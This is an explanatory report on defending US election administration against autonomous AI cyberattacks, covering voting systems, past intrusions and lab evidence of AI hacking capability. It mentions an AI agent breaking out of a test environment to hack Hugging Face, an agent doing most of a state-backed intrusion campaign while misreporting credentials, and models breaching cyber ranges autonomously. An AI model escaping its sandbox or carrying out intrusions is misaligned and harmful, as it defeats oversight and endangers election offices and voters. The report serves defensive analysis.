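# Protecting election administration against autonomous AI cyberattacks

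## How an election is run and where computers come in

Election administration is the work of registering voters, running polling places, counting ballots and declaring an official result. In the United States, local offices do most of this work under state rules. They use computers at nearly every step, including storing voter lists, checking people in at the polls, laying out and counting ballots, and publishing the totals. Anyone who can tamper with those computers or shut them down can interfere with an election.

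Until recently, a serious cyberattack needed skilled people at every stage. That has changed with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, with little human direction. An attacker's agent would look for a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, such as a programming mistake that lets a stranger read a private file. Many vulnerabilities sit in ordinary software for years without anyone building an exploit, which is a working way to use a vulnerability, partly because the work is slow and few people do it well.

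In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human hackers. *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* (Whelan, 2026) raises the further possibility that an agent pursuing an unrelated goal could damage an election system in the process. Whelan's example is an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Influence campaigns and deepfakes are a different problem with different remedies, except where somebody uses them to impersonate an election office.

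### Who runs each part

States typically make the rules and localities carry them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration*. Each state has a chief election official. Thirty-seven of these officials are secretaries of state and three are lieutenant governors, according to *Election Administration & Security*, from the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS). Counties have the main responsibility for running elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2025). Elsewhere, cities or townships may do the work, and Delaware runs elections in its three counties through one state system.

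The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) is the federal agency that certifies voting equipment and gives guidance, but it has no regulatory power over elections. The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, ranging from a few hundred registered voters to over 5 million, according to EAC's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). Most election offices are small, usually with a handful of staff, according to *Helping America Vote* (2025), a guide to the whole election process by EAC and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Offices add temporary poll workers for Election Day, and more than 770,000 people, most of them over 61, served in the 2024 general election (EAC, 2025).

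Election offices now get less specialist help from the federal government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which used to test their defences, lost about 1,000 employees to cuts. It published its security plan for the November 2026 elections 40 days before the vote, according to ABC News' *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026).

### The path of one vote

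Voting begins with registration, which every state except North Dakota requires. Motor-vehicle offices and other state agencies handled 55% of registrations in 2022, and online forms accounted for another 14%. The details go into the voter register, a database of eligible voters that the federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires each state to hold centrally. More than two-thirds of states run a top-down register, in which local staff work on terminals linked to one state platform. Others run a bottom-up register, in which local offices keep their own lists and upload them to the state, usually every night. Local offices in bottom-up states therefore also hold the data, which may help officials find out whether a record has changed.

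At the polling place, a poll worker looks up the voter in the pollbook. EAC found that 40% of jurisdictions used electronic pollbooks, which are tablets or laptops for checking in voters, in 2024. Some states link them live to the voter register, so that a person who has voted in one place cannot vote again in another. Other states forbid any internet connection, so staff load a copy of the register beforehand. NCSL and EAC state that pollbooks never connect to the voting equipment. A voter who is missing from the list can usually cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only after confirming that the person was eligible.

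About 30% of voters in 2024 voted by mail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* (2025). Mail voters don't check in with a pollbook. In 44 states, officials check that the ballot came from the right person, for example by comparing a signature or asking for a witness.

Staff have by now laid out the ballot in the election management system, the office software that defines ballots, programs the scanners and adds up their totals. The layout takes a lot of work because a US ballot can hold as many as 40 contests and the mix changes with the voter's address. Most voters mark a paper ballot by hand. Others use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot from the voter's choices. Many people with disabilities need one to vote without help.

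The expected split for 2026 was 69% hand-marked ballots, 27% marking devices and 4% paperless machines, which record votes without a paper trail, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026). The 4% figure looks high, because the MIT Election Lab names Louisiana as the only state still using paperless machines, and Louisiana has less than 2% of the country's population.

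A scanner then reads the ballot. In many polling places voters feed in their own ballots, and the machine can warn them if they have marked too many candidates. Mail ballots usually go through larger scanners at a central office, where staff load them in stacks and the voter cannot correct a mistake. For each ballot the scanner can keep a cast-vote record, which lists electronically the choices it read. Before the polls open, poll workers print a report to confirm that the counter is at zero. When the polls close, they print the poll tape, a paper printout of the machine's totals, and state law often requires them to post the results outside the building.

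The next step is to add up the votes. In Fremont County, Wyoming, couriers, usually off-duty police officers, bring the memory sticks, tapes and reports to the county office in a locked bank bag, while the ballots stay in a sealed box. Staff load the sticks and combine the Election Day, early and mail totals in the election management system. The counting computers are physically separated from any machine on a network, an arrangement called an air gap, so staff carry a copy of the totals to a networked computer and publish it on a results website.

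The results on that website are unofficial. In 2020, offices had counted 35% of the national vote an hour after the last polls closed and 90% after 24 hours, and they needed three weeks to reach 99%. Totals normally change for days, but those changes are easy to present as suspicious.

Local officials then conduct the canvass, in which they compare the number of people who voted with the number of ballots, decide which provisional ballots to count, and trace the cause of any mismatch. For example, if a voter checks in but leaves without voting, the two numbers will differ by one, and a poll worker's note should explain why. Local deadlines for the canvass range from the day after the election in Alaska to 38 days after it in California. Most states also audit the count by comparing machine totals with paper records. The last step is certification, the official act that makes the result final,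 though a recount or court case can still follow. Federal law requires election offices to keep the ballots for 22 months.

### Which systems an attacker could reach

*Securing U.S. Elections* (Hodgson, Chan et al., 2022), a study for CISA by the research institute RAND, divides election systems into five components: voter registration, pollbooks, voting machines, tabulation equipment and official websites. It rates the risk to each by how likely an attack is to succeed, how far the effects would spread (one polling place, one jurisdiction or a whole state) and how badly they would hinder officials. The election office's own email and network, and the companies that supply the equipment, belong on the list too, because so much of the work passes through them.

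| System | Normally touches the internet? | What its failure would do | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter register | Yes: online forms, lookup pages, links to other agencies | Missing or altered voters, queues, a rush of provisional ballots | Offline backups, paper registration forms, voters looking up their own entries |
| Office email and network | Yes, all day | Staff locked out; stolen files; false instructions from a genuine address | Little on paper; a phone call to a known number |
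| Electronic pollbooks | Varies: a live link in some states, a preloaded copy in others | Slow or stopped check-in; voters wrongly shown as having voted | A paper pollbook printed beforehand |
| Election management system | No | Wrong ballot layouts, badly programmed scanners, wrong totals for a whole county | Pre-election test results, poll tapes added up by hand, the paper ballots |
| Marking devices and scanners | No | Misprinted or misread votes; queues when machines break | The printed ballot, if the voter reads it; a hand count of the paper |
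| Results website | Yes | Missing or false totals on election night, with no effect on the official count | Poll tapes and the canvass totals |
| Suppliers | Yes, on their own networks | The same fault in many offices at once | Each office's own tests, and the paper ballots |

Election systems connected to the internet mostly affect who can vote without trouble and what the public hears on election night. The systems that produce the count are normally kept offline, though NCSL and EAC list this separation, called an air gap, among the measures that offices may take. Even with an air gap, data has to move on removable drives, at least to bring the totals out.

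Federal testing is strongest for voting equipment, which is the least exposed to attack. That programme is almost 20 years old, and most states rely on it. The programme for electronic pollbooks is recent and voluntary. According to EAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the commission had reached only version 0.5 of its guidelines for voter registers and was still preparing a report on wider security testing for election-night reporting, with both due in 2026. States protect their registers in other ways, but without a federal standard, outsiders have less information for judging how secure those registers are.

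Office email has the weakest entry in the last column because people can recount physical ballots but have no equivalent check for messages. Castro (2026) reported in *How secure are the 2026 midterms?* that the security company Check Point found credentials linked to nine email addresses at the Oklahoma State Election Board, though its researchers could not confirm that the passwords still worked. Criminals can also impersonate an office without breaking in, and have sent voters messages that imitate election notices when people expect them. Check Point also counted 4,394 new web domains containing "vote" and 1,036 containing "election" between 1 September and 1 October 2026. Campaigns and civic groups must account for some of those, so the count shows how many similar domains an impersonator could hide among, not how many impersonators there are.

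Many of the 10,000 election offices depend on the same suppliers. A local office often buys maintenance, staff training and ballot programming from the company that sold it its machines. Most counties that use electronic pollbooks use commercial ones, outside companies built some of the state registers, and a handful of vendors sell the software for reporting results. A weakness in one supplier's product or service can therefore affect thousands of offices.

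### Four different harms

Security specialists usually sort attacks by what they damage: confidentiality, integrity (whether data is correct) or availability (whether a system works when people need it). The RAND researchers used these categories and added that any such attack might also hurt public confidence. This gives four kinds of harm to elections, which differ in whether anyone can undo them.

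Changing the outcome of an election is the most serious harm an attack could do. RAND researchers ranked integrity attacks on voting machines and tabulation highest for severity, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. Changing the outcome is also harder than changing a vote count, because the false votes have to overcome the winner's margin and survive every check between election night and certification. If the paper ballots are intact and someone counts them in time, officials can correct the result.

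Stopping or slowing the vote is much easier than altering ballots. In 2022 Fremont County tried out new electronic pollbooks, and they went down for an hour without any attack. Queues formed, and the county clerk recalled that some people chose not to vote. An attacker who caused a similar outage in neighbourhoods that favour one party might tilt a close race, and a recount could not correct for the people who didn't vote.

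Ballot secrecy is broken when somebody learns how a particular person voted, which exposes voters to bribery and threats. People often confuse this with the theft of voter data. Voter registers list names, addresses and which elections each person voted in, but never how they voted, and campaigns can already obtain much of what the registers contain legally. A stolen register can still do harm by helping an impersonator sound convincing, but it doesn't reveal anyone's vote.

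Trust in an election can also be destroyed when nothing has really been changed. In October 2026 Dolly Parton's sister said that a voting machine had switched her vote, and officials found no evidence that it had (Nissenbaum, *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, 2026). On Election Day, equipment problems in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering (DiMolfetta, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, 2026). The same day, Washington State blocked an attack on its online map of ballot drop boxes, which has no connection with the count (KIRO 7, *WA midterm election 2026*, 2026). An attacker who only wants to create doubt can pick whichever target is easiest, and taking a results website offline for an evening would work very well.

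### Keeping attackers out, and catching the damage

Many election defences, such as strong passwords, software updates, network monitoring, locked rooms and air gaps, work by keeping attackers out. How well most of them work depends on who the attacker is. For example, in a 2016 assessment that became public as DHS (2020), Department of Homeland Security analysts judged that an attack on voting machines wide enough to affect a national election would take several years and resources that only a nation-state has, and that it would almost certainly be noticed. They based this partly on the diversity of the equipment and the need for physical access to nearly every machine.

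AI agents weaken some of those reasons more than others. An attack takes less human labour when agents can do the work. The diversity of equipment is an obstacle partly because studying each kind takes labour, and someone with many agents can study many kinds at once. AI agents have done much less to remove the need to get physically near a machine in a locked county storeroom.

Other defences detect and correct the damage, whatever caused it. For example, officials can count a sample of paper ballots by hand and compare it with the machine totals. Provided an attacker cannot also tamper with the paper, this check works equally well whether the error came from a foreign intelligence service, an AI agent, a dishonest employee or a bad setting, and however skilled the attacker is. Engineers call the property behind this software independence, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot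 cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, bases its case in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) largely on this distinction. The paper argues that election officials do not depend on cybersecurity alone. In 2016 voters cast a quarter of all votes on paperless systems, but now nearly every vote has a paper record that people can review by hand. The paper concludes that AI changes the threat in degree but not in kind. That conclusion is fair for the paper records and the count checks. It is less reassuring for the other protections the paper lists, such as network monitoring and multifactor authentication, because a stronger attacker could defeat them.

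Detection requires someone to make a record before the trouble starts, keep it away from the computers and check it while there is still time to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, almost 93% of states and territories reported testing their equipment for accuracy in 2024, but only about 66% reported audits of the count and 57% reported audits that reconcile the numbers of ballots. The MIT Election Lab finds that all 50 states now audit the count in some form. Different definitions and the inclusion of territories in the survey may explain part of the gap.

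Voter registers are less well backed up than ballots. Every state backs up its register and all but one keep a copy offline, but some do not regularly test their backups. Several states that use electronic pollbooks do not require local offices to keep paper ones in reserve, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report*.

Some harms also cannot be repaired after they are detected. A hand count can restore the right winner, a paper pollbook can keep a queue moving, and evidence that outsiders can inspect may win back some trust. But once a stranger learns how a person voted, nothing can make that vote secret again. Ballot secrecy therefore needs protection in advance, by keeping attackers out or, better, by never storing anything that links a voter to a ballot.

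## What past intrusions reached

Since 2014, outsiders have broken into election bodies in several countries, and insiders in several American counties have let other people in. Prosecutors, parliamentary committees and data regulators investigated many of these cases. Their findings are fairly detailed about which systems the intruders entered, but include much less about whether anyone else got in unnoticed.

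### Ukraine in 2014, the United States in 2016 and 2020

Four days before Ukraine's presidential election on 25 May 2014, attackers disabled much of the Central Election Commission's network. The software that displays the count in real time did not work properly for nearly 20 hours, according to Nikolay Koval, who headed the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. On election evening, the attackers planted a false results graphic that showed a far-right candidate, Dmytro Yarosh, with 37% of the vote. He actually received less than 1%. Koval wrote that the graphic appeared on the commission's website twelve minutes before the polls closed, but according to other accounts, officials removed it before the results went live. Russian television broadcast the false result that night.

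Ukrainians vote on paper and poll workers count the ballots by hand, so the attack could not affect the count itself. A group calling itself CyberBerkut claimed responsibility. In 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed CyberBerkut as one of the cover names of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The GRU also ran the best-documented operation against American elections. According to the indictment of twelve GRU officers that Special Counsel Robert Mueller obtained in July 2018, the hackers broke into the website of a state board of elections in the summer of 2016 and stole data on about 500,000 voters, including dates of birth and partial Social Security numbers. The state was Illinois, whose own estimates of the loss were lower. The indictment also describes a break-in at a company that supplied software for checking voter registrations. Shortly before the election,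 the hackers imitated that company's address to send more than 100 malicious emails to election staff in Florida. Press reports identified the company as VR Systems, a Florida pollbook supplier, which denied being breached. Mueller's 2019 report added that the FBI believed the GRU had entered the network of at least one Florida county, and the state's governor then said that two counties had been breached.

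The Senate Intelligence Committee found in its 2019 volume on election infrastructure that the Russian operation had probably targeted all 50 states, mostly by scanning for weaknesses. In Illinois, the hackers could have changed or deleted voter records. The committee saw no evidence that they had done so, or that anyone had changed a vote. The attribution to Russia is among the firmest in this field, since prosecutors, intelligence agencies and senators of both parties agree on it. No court has tested the charges, because the defendants never stood trial.

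Iran used stolen voter data to intimidate American voters in 2020. According to a November 2021 US indictment of two Iranian contractors, their group probed about eleven state election websites in September and October 2020 and downloaded data on more than 100,000 voters from one badly configured system. Alaska had disclosed a matching breach in December 2020, affecting about 113,000 people. The group then sent emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation, threatening Democratic voters who did not switch to Donald Trump. It also circulated a fake video of someone casting fraudulent ballots with stolen details. American officials publicly blamed Iran about a day after the emails went out, which is unusually fast. Neither the indictment nor Alaska's disclosure describes any change to the voter register.

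### The UK breach and India's "almost 70" attacks

The longest of these intrusions was at the UK Electoral Commission, which regulates elections and party finance but does not run the voting. Hackers had access to its email server from August 2021 to October 2022. They got in by impersonating a user account and exploiting known vulnerabilities that the Commission had not fixed, according to Local Government Lawyer's report on a reprimand from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. Suppliers had published the fixes months before. The ICO also criticised the Commission's password practices and judged that basic precautions would very probably have prevented the breach.

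The UK Electoral Commission's hacked servers held personal information on about 40 million people. In February 2026, the MP who answers for the Commission in Parliament said the hackers had been active in the systems holding its email, control systems and copies of the electoral registers (Parallel Parliament, *Electoral Commission*, 2026). The Commission admitted that it did not know for sure which files they had opened (Reid, *UK's Electoral Commission says 'hostile actors' had access to voting registers*, 2023). The register copies listed the name and address of anyone who registered to vote between 2014 and 2022, except those who registered anonymously for their safety (Waltham Forest Council, *Electoral Commission Cyber Attack*).

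These were reference copies. Local councils hold the working registers and lost nothing, so the breach did not affect anyone's right to vote. The Commission's chief executive, Shaun McNally, argued that a cyberattack could hardly influence a British election because the process is so dispersed and still depends on paper documents and counting (*Hackers may have access to information on millions of British voters*, The Star, 2023). His argument is sound for the count, but it does not excuse the delay in telling voters, who heard in August 2023, ten months after the discovery. The Commission had told the ICO within three days, and said it delayed telling the public because it needed to shut the hackers out and work out the extent of the breach.

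In March 2024 the British government blamed the breach on China, though its cyber security centre rated it "highly likely", not certain, that an entity affiliated with the Chinese state was responsible. The motive is less clear. The Conversation suggested influencing elections as one possible aim of such attacks, but gave no evidence that it was the aim here.

This is most likely the "recently revealed hack on UK elections" that Whelan cites as proof that cyberattacks on elections are coming. If so, the description is misleading, because the breach had been public for three years and reached a regulator's office. The British government does take the wider risk seriously, and added interference in the democratic process to its National Risk Register in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, 2026).

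Whelan also mentions India's report of "almost 70 cyberattacks on its national elections". The figure probably comes from a May 2026 statement by the Election Commission of India. The commission said that its online platform, ECINET, had countered more than 68 lakh (6.8 million) malicious hits on 4 May, according to News On AIR's *ECINET played important role in real-time monitoring during Assembly elections* (2026). The elections were for five state assemblies, and the targets included the portal that publishes results.

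A hit is one request to a server. One person with a script can send thousands, so 6.8 million hits could come from a few attackers or a great many. The headline of ThePrint's *Over 68 lakh attempts foiled on counting day* (2026) called them attempts to hack the portal, which goes further than the commission did. A count of blocked requests also doesn't show whether any others got through. In October 2026 a security researcher said that the commission and India's cyber security agency had known of flaws in ECINET since July. The agency had confirmed one fix, but many critical vulnerabilities remained, according to Hindustan Times' *ECINET flaws were flagged to poll body, cyber-security agency CERT-In in July* (2026).

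### Criminals at local offices

Most attacks on American local government come from criminals who want money. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, hit Hall County, Georgia, on 7 October 2020, less than a month before the presidential election. It knocked out the county's phones and a database of voter signatures that staff used to check mail ballots. Staff could still check signatures against the state's system and paper registration cards, but more slowly. The county said voting was unaffected. A known ransomware gang later published some of the county's files.

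In January 2024, ransomware disabled phones, court systems and tax systems in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. A gang called LockBit claimed responsibility. The attack did not reach an election system, but it interrupted some election work because Georgia's election officials cut the county's link to the state voter register as a precaution. The presidential primary went ahead in March.

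In October 2023 a criminal group offered voter records from Washington, DC, for sale. The District's Board of Elections traced the theft to a server at the company that hosted its website. The board first thought the thieves had details of fewer than 4,000 voters, but two weeks later it warned that they might have had access to the entire register, including partial Social Security numbers. Because the thieves got in through the company's server, the board's own defences were largely irrelevant.

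The same kind of attack continued in 2026. In its report on threats to the midterms, Check Point cited ransomware at Winona County, Minnesota, and Foster City, California. According to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says*, Check Point warned that such an attack can delay public information and undermine confidence even if it doesn't reach the election office.

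### Romania in 2024 and Arizona in 2025

Romania is the only country in this record where a court annulled an election, and the cyberattacks around the vote are easily mistaken for the reason. In a document made public on 4 December 2024, the domestic intelligence service counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems around the first round of the presidential vote on 24 November. Attackers had compromised a map server connected to the electoral authority's internal network, and login details for election websites had appeared on Russian-language criminal forums. The service judged that the attacker had the resources of a state but did not publish proof of which state.

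The Constitutional Court annulled the first round two days later, mainly because of undeclared campaign money and manipulation on social media. The week before, it had ordered a recount of the paper ballots, which confirmed the totals, and had then upheld the result. The 85,000 figure, like India's, is a count of attempts.

In June 2025, just after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, hackers got into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced several candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. State officials said the voter register was separate and unharmed. They suspected hackers linked to Iran because of the timing and the images, though anyone could have chosen those.

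Arizona's officials also complained about weak support from CISA. The agency was largely absent from the November 2025 elections in several states, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that CISA's resources would be available to states again before the midterms. The Arizona Secretary of State welcomed the offer in *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026) but added that the state "will not be caught holding its breath".

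### Insiders who copied voting software

In several American counties, local officials have also given outsiders access to the equipment that programs and counts ballots. In January 2021, people working for allies of Donald Trump copied software and data from the voting system at the election office in Coffee County, Georgia. In May 2021, Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, helped an unauthorised man use another person's security badge to copy the hard drive of the county's election management system. The people involved were looking for evidence that someone had rigged the 2020 election. A Colorado jury convicted Peters in August 2024. In Michigan, outsiders obtained ballot scanners from local clerks in Roscommon, Missaukee and Barry counties in 2021, which led to criminal charges in 2023. Officials in Fulton County, Pennsylvania, let an outside firm examine their voting equipment.

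There is no evidence that the people who got into voting systems in Coffee and Mesa counties changed votes, and they got access after the 2020 count was over. The lasting damage is that copies of the voting software spread. An attacker normally has to get near a machine to study it closely, but someone with a copy of the software can search it for vulnerabilities at home for as long as they like, and the county cannot take the copy back. Both counties had to replace equipment, which removes the risk of leftover tampering but not the risk to other counties that use the same software.

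### The November 2026 midterms

During the previous midterms, in November 2022, floods of traffic made public websites in a few states unreachable at times, but no known digital interference affected the count, according to Bangor Daily News (2022). Mississippi had the worst outages, and the Mississippi Secretary of State (2022) could not say where the traffic came from. PBS reported that residents could not look up their polling place on the state's site during the outages, but the voter register was in a separate database and the state did not publish same-day results on the site.

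In the run-up to the 3 November 2026 election, Check Point found about 9,500 exposed logins linked to ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, and 6,500 linked to its Republican counterpart, WinRed. On 26 October the Federal Election Commission's electronic filing system went down after reported hacking attempts, and it was still down the next day. Campaigns and political groups could not use it to file the rapid spending reports that federal law requires in the last days of a race, according to Silverman (2026), in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt*. The commission did not say whether the hackers had got in. It enforces campaign-finance law and has no part in running polling places or counting ballots.

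Election Day itself was mostly routine. In *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, Fifield and Elkind (2026) reported that the feared disruptions had largely not occurred, though many of those fears concerned federal intervention in the voting and had little to do with hackers. In *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, DiMolfetta (2026) described those attempts and five spikes in traffic to a state office's ballot drop box locator. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation. A bomb threat, which requires no hacking, briefly moved voting outdoors at one polling place in Ohio.

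Washington may well be the state with the five spikes. Its secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, told KIRO 7 on Election Day about a recent attack on his office's map of drop boxes. Hobbs presented it as a success for the state's defences, but the surge in traffic took the page down for a time. The map made some sense as a target, because 72% of the state's voters return their ballots through drop boxes. Hobbs also said that about 20,000 ballots in the August primary had gone uncounted because they arrived too late in the post. None of the intrusions described here is known to have caused the loss of anywhere near that many votes.

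These accounts all date from Election Day, when intrusions may not yet have been detected or disclosed. Illinois took about three weeks to notice the hackers in 2016, and Florida voters didn't learn about the hackers in their state for more than two years. Fewer people may also have been watching for intrusions in 2026 than in 2022 because of CISA's cuts, so the lack of reported intrusions is weaker evidence that none occurred than it was in 2022. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would end the agency's election security programme, including its support for sharing information among states.

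### How the intrusions came to light

Outsiders who broke in over a network reached voter registers, websites and office systems. Nobody has publicly documented an outsider reaching counting equipment without help from staff. This is roughly what one would expect if air gaps and locked rooms work, but it also reflects the attackers' usual goals of money, data or attention. The public accounts do not attribute any of these intrusions to an AI agent.

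The record is biased, though, because it contains only the intrusions that somebody noticed. The table lists how long each one took to detect and what exposed it.

| Case | Time from entry to discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2014 | Entry date unclear; damage obvious at once | The commission's network stopped working |
| Illinois, 2016 | About three weeks | The register's server slowed down under the load |
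| Iranian theft of voter data, 2020 | About a month | The group emailed threats to voters |
| UK Electoral Commission, 2021–22 | 14 months | Suspicious activity on the Commission's systems |
| Washington, DC, 2023 | Not public | The thieves advertised the data |
| Hall and Fulton counties, 2020 and 2024 | Entry dates not public; damage obvious at once | Phones and files stopped working |
| Mesa County, 2021 | About ten weeks | Passwords for the equipment appeared online |
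| Coffee County, 2021 | Over a year before it became public | A recorded phone call that surfaced in a lawsuit |

Attackers who wanted attention or money usually revealed themselves. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and a false results graphic is useless if nobody sees it. Quieter intruders went undetected much longer, and some were discovered largely by luck. The hackers in Illinois extracted data so fast that the server struggled, and a more patient group might have stayed for months. In the Coffee County case, one of the people involved described the visit on the phone to an activist who happened to be suing Georgia over its voting machines and who recorded the call.

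An intruder who only read a voter register would leave nothing for voters or poll workers to see. Small changes to the register would be visible but easy to mistake for clerical errors. For example, if someone altered 200 addresses in a county with 100 polling places, about two voters at each would find a problem with their record, which happens at any election. Officials would have to compare the register with an older copy to find the pattern.

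Federal investigators may not examine suspect election equipment until years after a vote. In Durham County, North Carolina, electronic pollbooks supplied by VR Systems malfunctioned on Election Day in 2016, and the county switched to paper while queues grew. A contractor working for the county blamed staff mistakes, but the Department of Homeland Security did not examine the pollbook laptops until 2019. That December, it reported that it had found no conclusive sign of an intruder.

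A hacker who knew the area could alter a count while keeping the totals plausible, and the machines would show no errors. The only dependable way to detect the change would be to count enough of the paper ballots by hand and compare the results with the machine count.

### Whether anyone has changed a vote

In October 2022 the FBI and CISA said they had no reporting suggesting that cyber activity had ever stopped a registered voter from casting a ballot, compromised the integrity of any ballot or affected the accuracy of registration data. After the 2020 election, US intelligence agencies found no indication that a foreign actor had tried to alter any technical part of the voting process. The Senate committee's findings on 2016 are consistent with both statements.

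These statements depend on how thoroughly anyone looked. In an earlier summary, from May 2018, the Senate committee said it had limited information on whether state and local officials had examined their systems forensically, and acknowledged that further activity might have gone undiscovered. The quarter of 2016 votes cast on paperless systems left no paper record to check the machines against.

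The claim about ballots is now the best supported of the three in the 2022 statement, because officials can check the paper ballots and in some contests have checked all of them. Georgia recounted about five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed the winner. The recount shows that tampering with machines did not decide that race, though it doesn't prove that nobody ever tampered with one.

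The claim about registration data is weaker, because most states have no equivalent of a hand count for a voter register, and the hackers in Illinois could have changed records. The claim that no cyberattack has ever stopped a registered voter from voting is the hardest to support, because an election office cannot count the people who stayed at home after finding the polling-place website down, as it was in Mississippi in 2022.

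## What autonomous AI changes for an attacker

No one has publicly attributed an attack on an election office to an AI agent, so the evidence about agents comes from laboratory tests, reports of real attacks on other organisations, and forecasts. Laboratory tests record precisely what a model did, but they usually take place on simulated networks that nobody is defending. The agencies that publish reports of real attacks give few details about the victims.

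AI agents could help an attacker reach more targets at once, keep up an attack for longer, spend less money, or need less skill. The evidence is much better for some of these changes than for others.

### Scale

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of a real cyberattack campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. It had detected the campaign that September and judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group was behind it. The group used Anthropic's own coding tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The agent sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information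 as secret, so its operators had to check the results.

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to verify the account. The company could see the campaign only because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private computers leaves no such record with an AI company.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks of this kind since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent software that security testers had built to check defences. The best-known of these tools is ARTEX, and one reported victim was the European Commission.

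On 5 December the FBI said in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running such campaigns worldwide since at least October, and that their targets included government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI. The FBI named no victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on state and local governments. This is the closest the public evidence comes to election offices, many of which share a network or an IT department with the rest of their county.

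On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Officials said then that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The two statements are probably compatible, since the autumn attacks exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

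On 16 October, the FBI and CISA issued a joint notice about the midterms, warning that AI could make phishing messages sent in the name of an election authority or a campaign more convincing, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or personal data. In June, Check Point had also predicted more phishing, but it found no sign of widespread attacks on voting systems or vote counting, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers targeting 2026 midterm elections, report says* (2026).

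Phishing is probably where scale matters most to election offices. The GRU's emails to Florida election staff in 2016 all imitated one supplier. A language model could write a different message for each of the 10,000 US election offices, with the right names and deadlines.

### Persistence

An agent can keep retrying a failed attack for as long as someone pays for the computing. The best evidence for this comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated networks for practising attacks, called cyber ranges.

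In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant any way in. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

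The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from doing such work, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Nobody was defending the network either. The lack of defenders matters most for persistence, because an agent could keep trying without being caught. On a real network, each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. The FBI lists some of the signs, such as sudden bursts of traffic and failed requests that are retried in altered form almost at once.

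The FBI considers people too slow at spotting those signs, so it advises organisations to set their systems to cut off stolen accounts and affected computers automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. Election offices need to be careful with this advice during voting hours, when an automatic cut-off could take their pollbooks offline.

The length of the tasks that models can complete has also grown quickly. The institute estimates this by comparing models with human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The faster rate would increase the length almost sixfold in a year, and newer models then exceeded the projections. None of these tests measured whether an agent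 could stay hidden in a defended network for months, as the hackers did at the UK Electoral Commission.

### Cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9.

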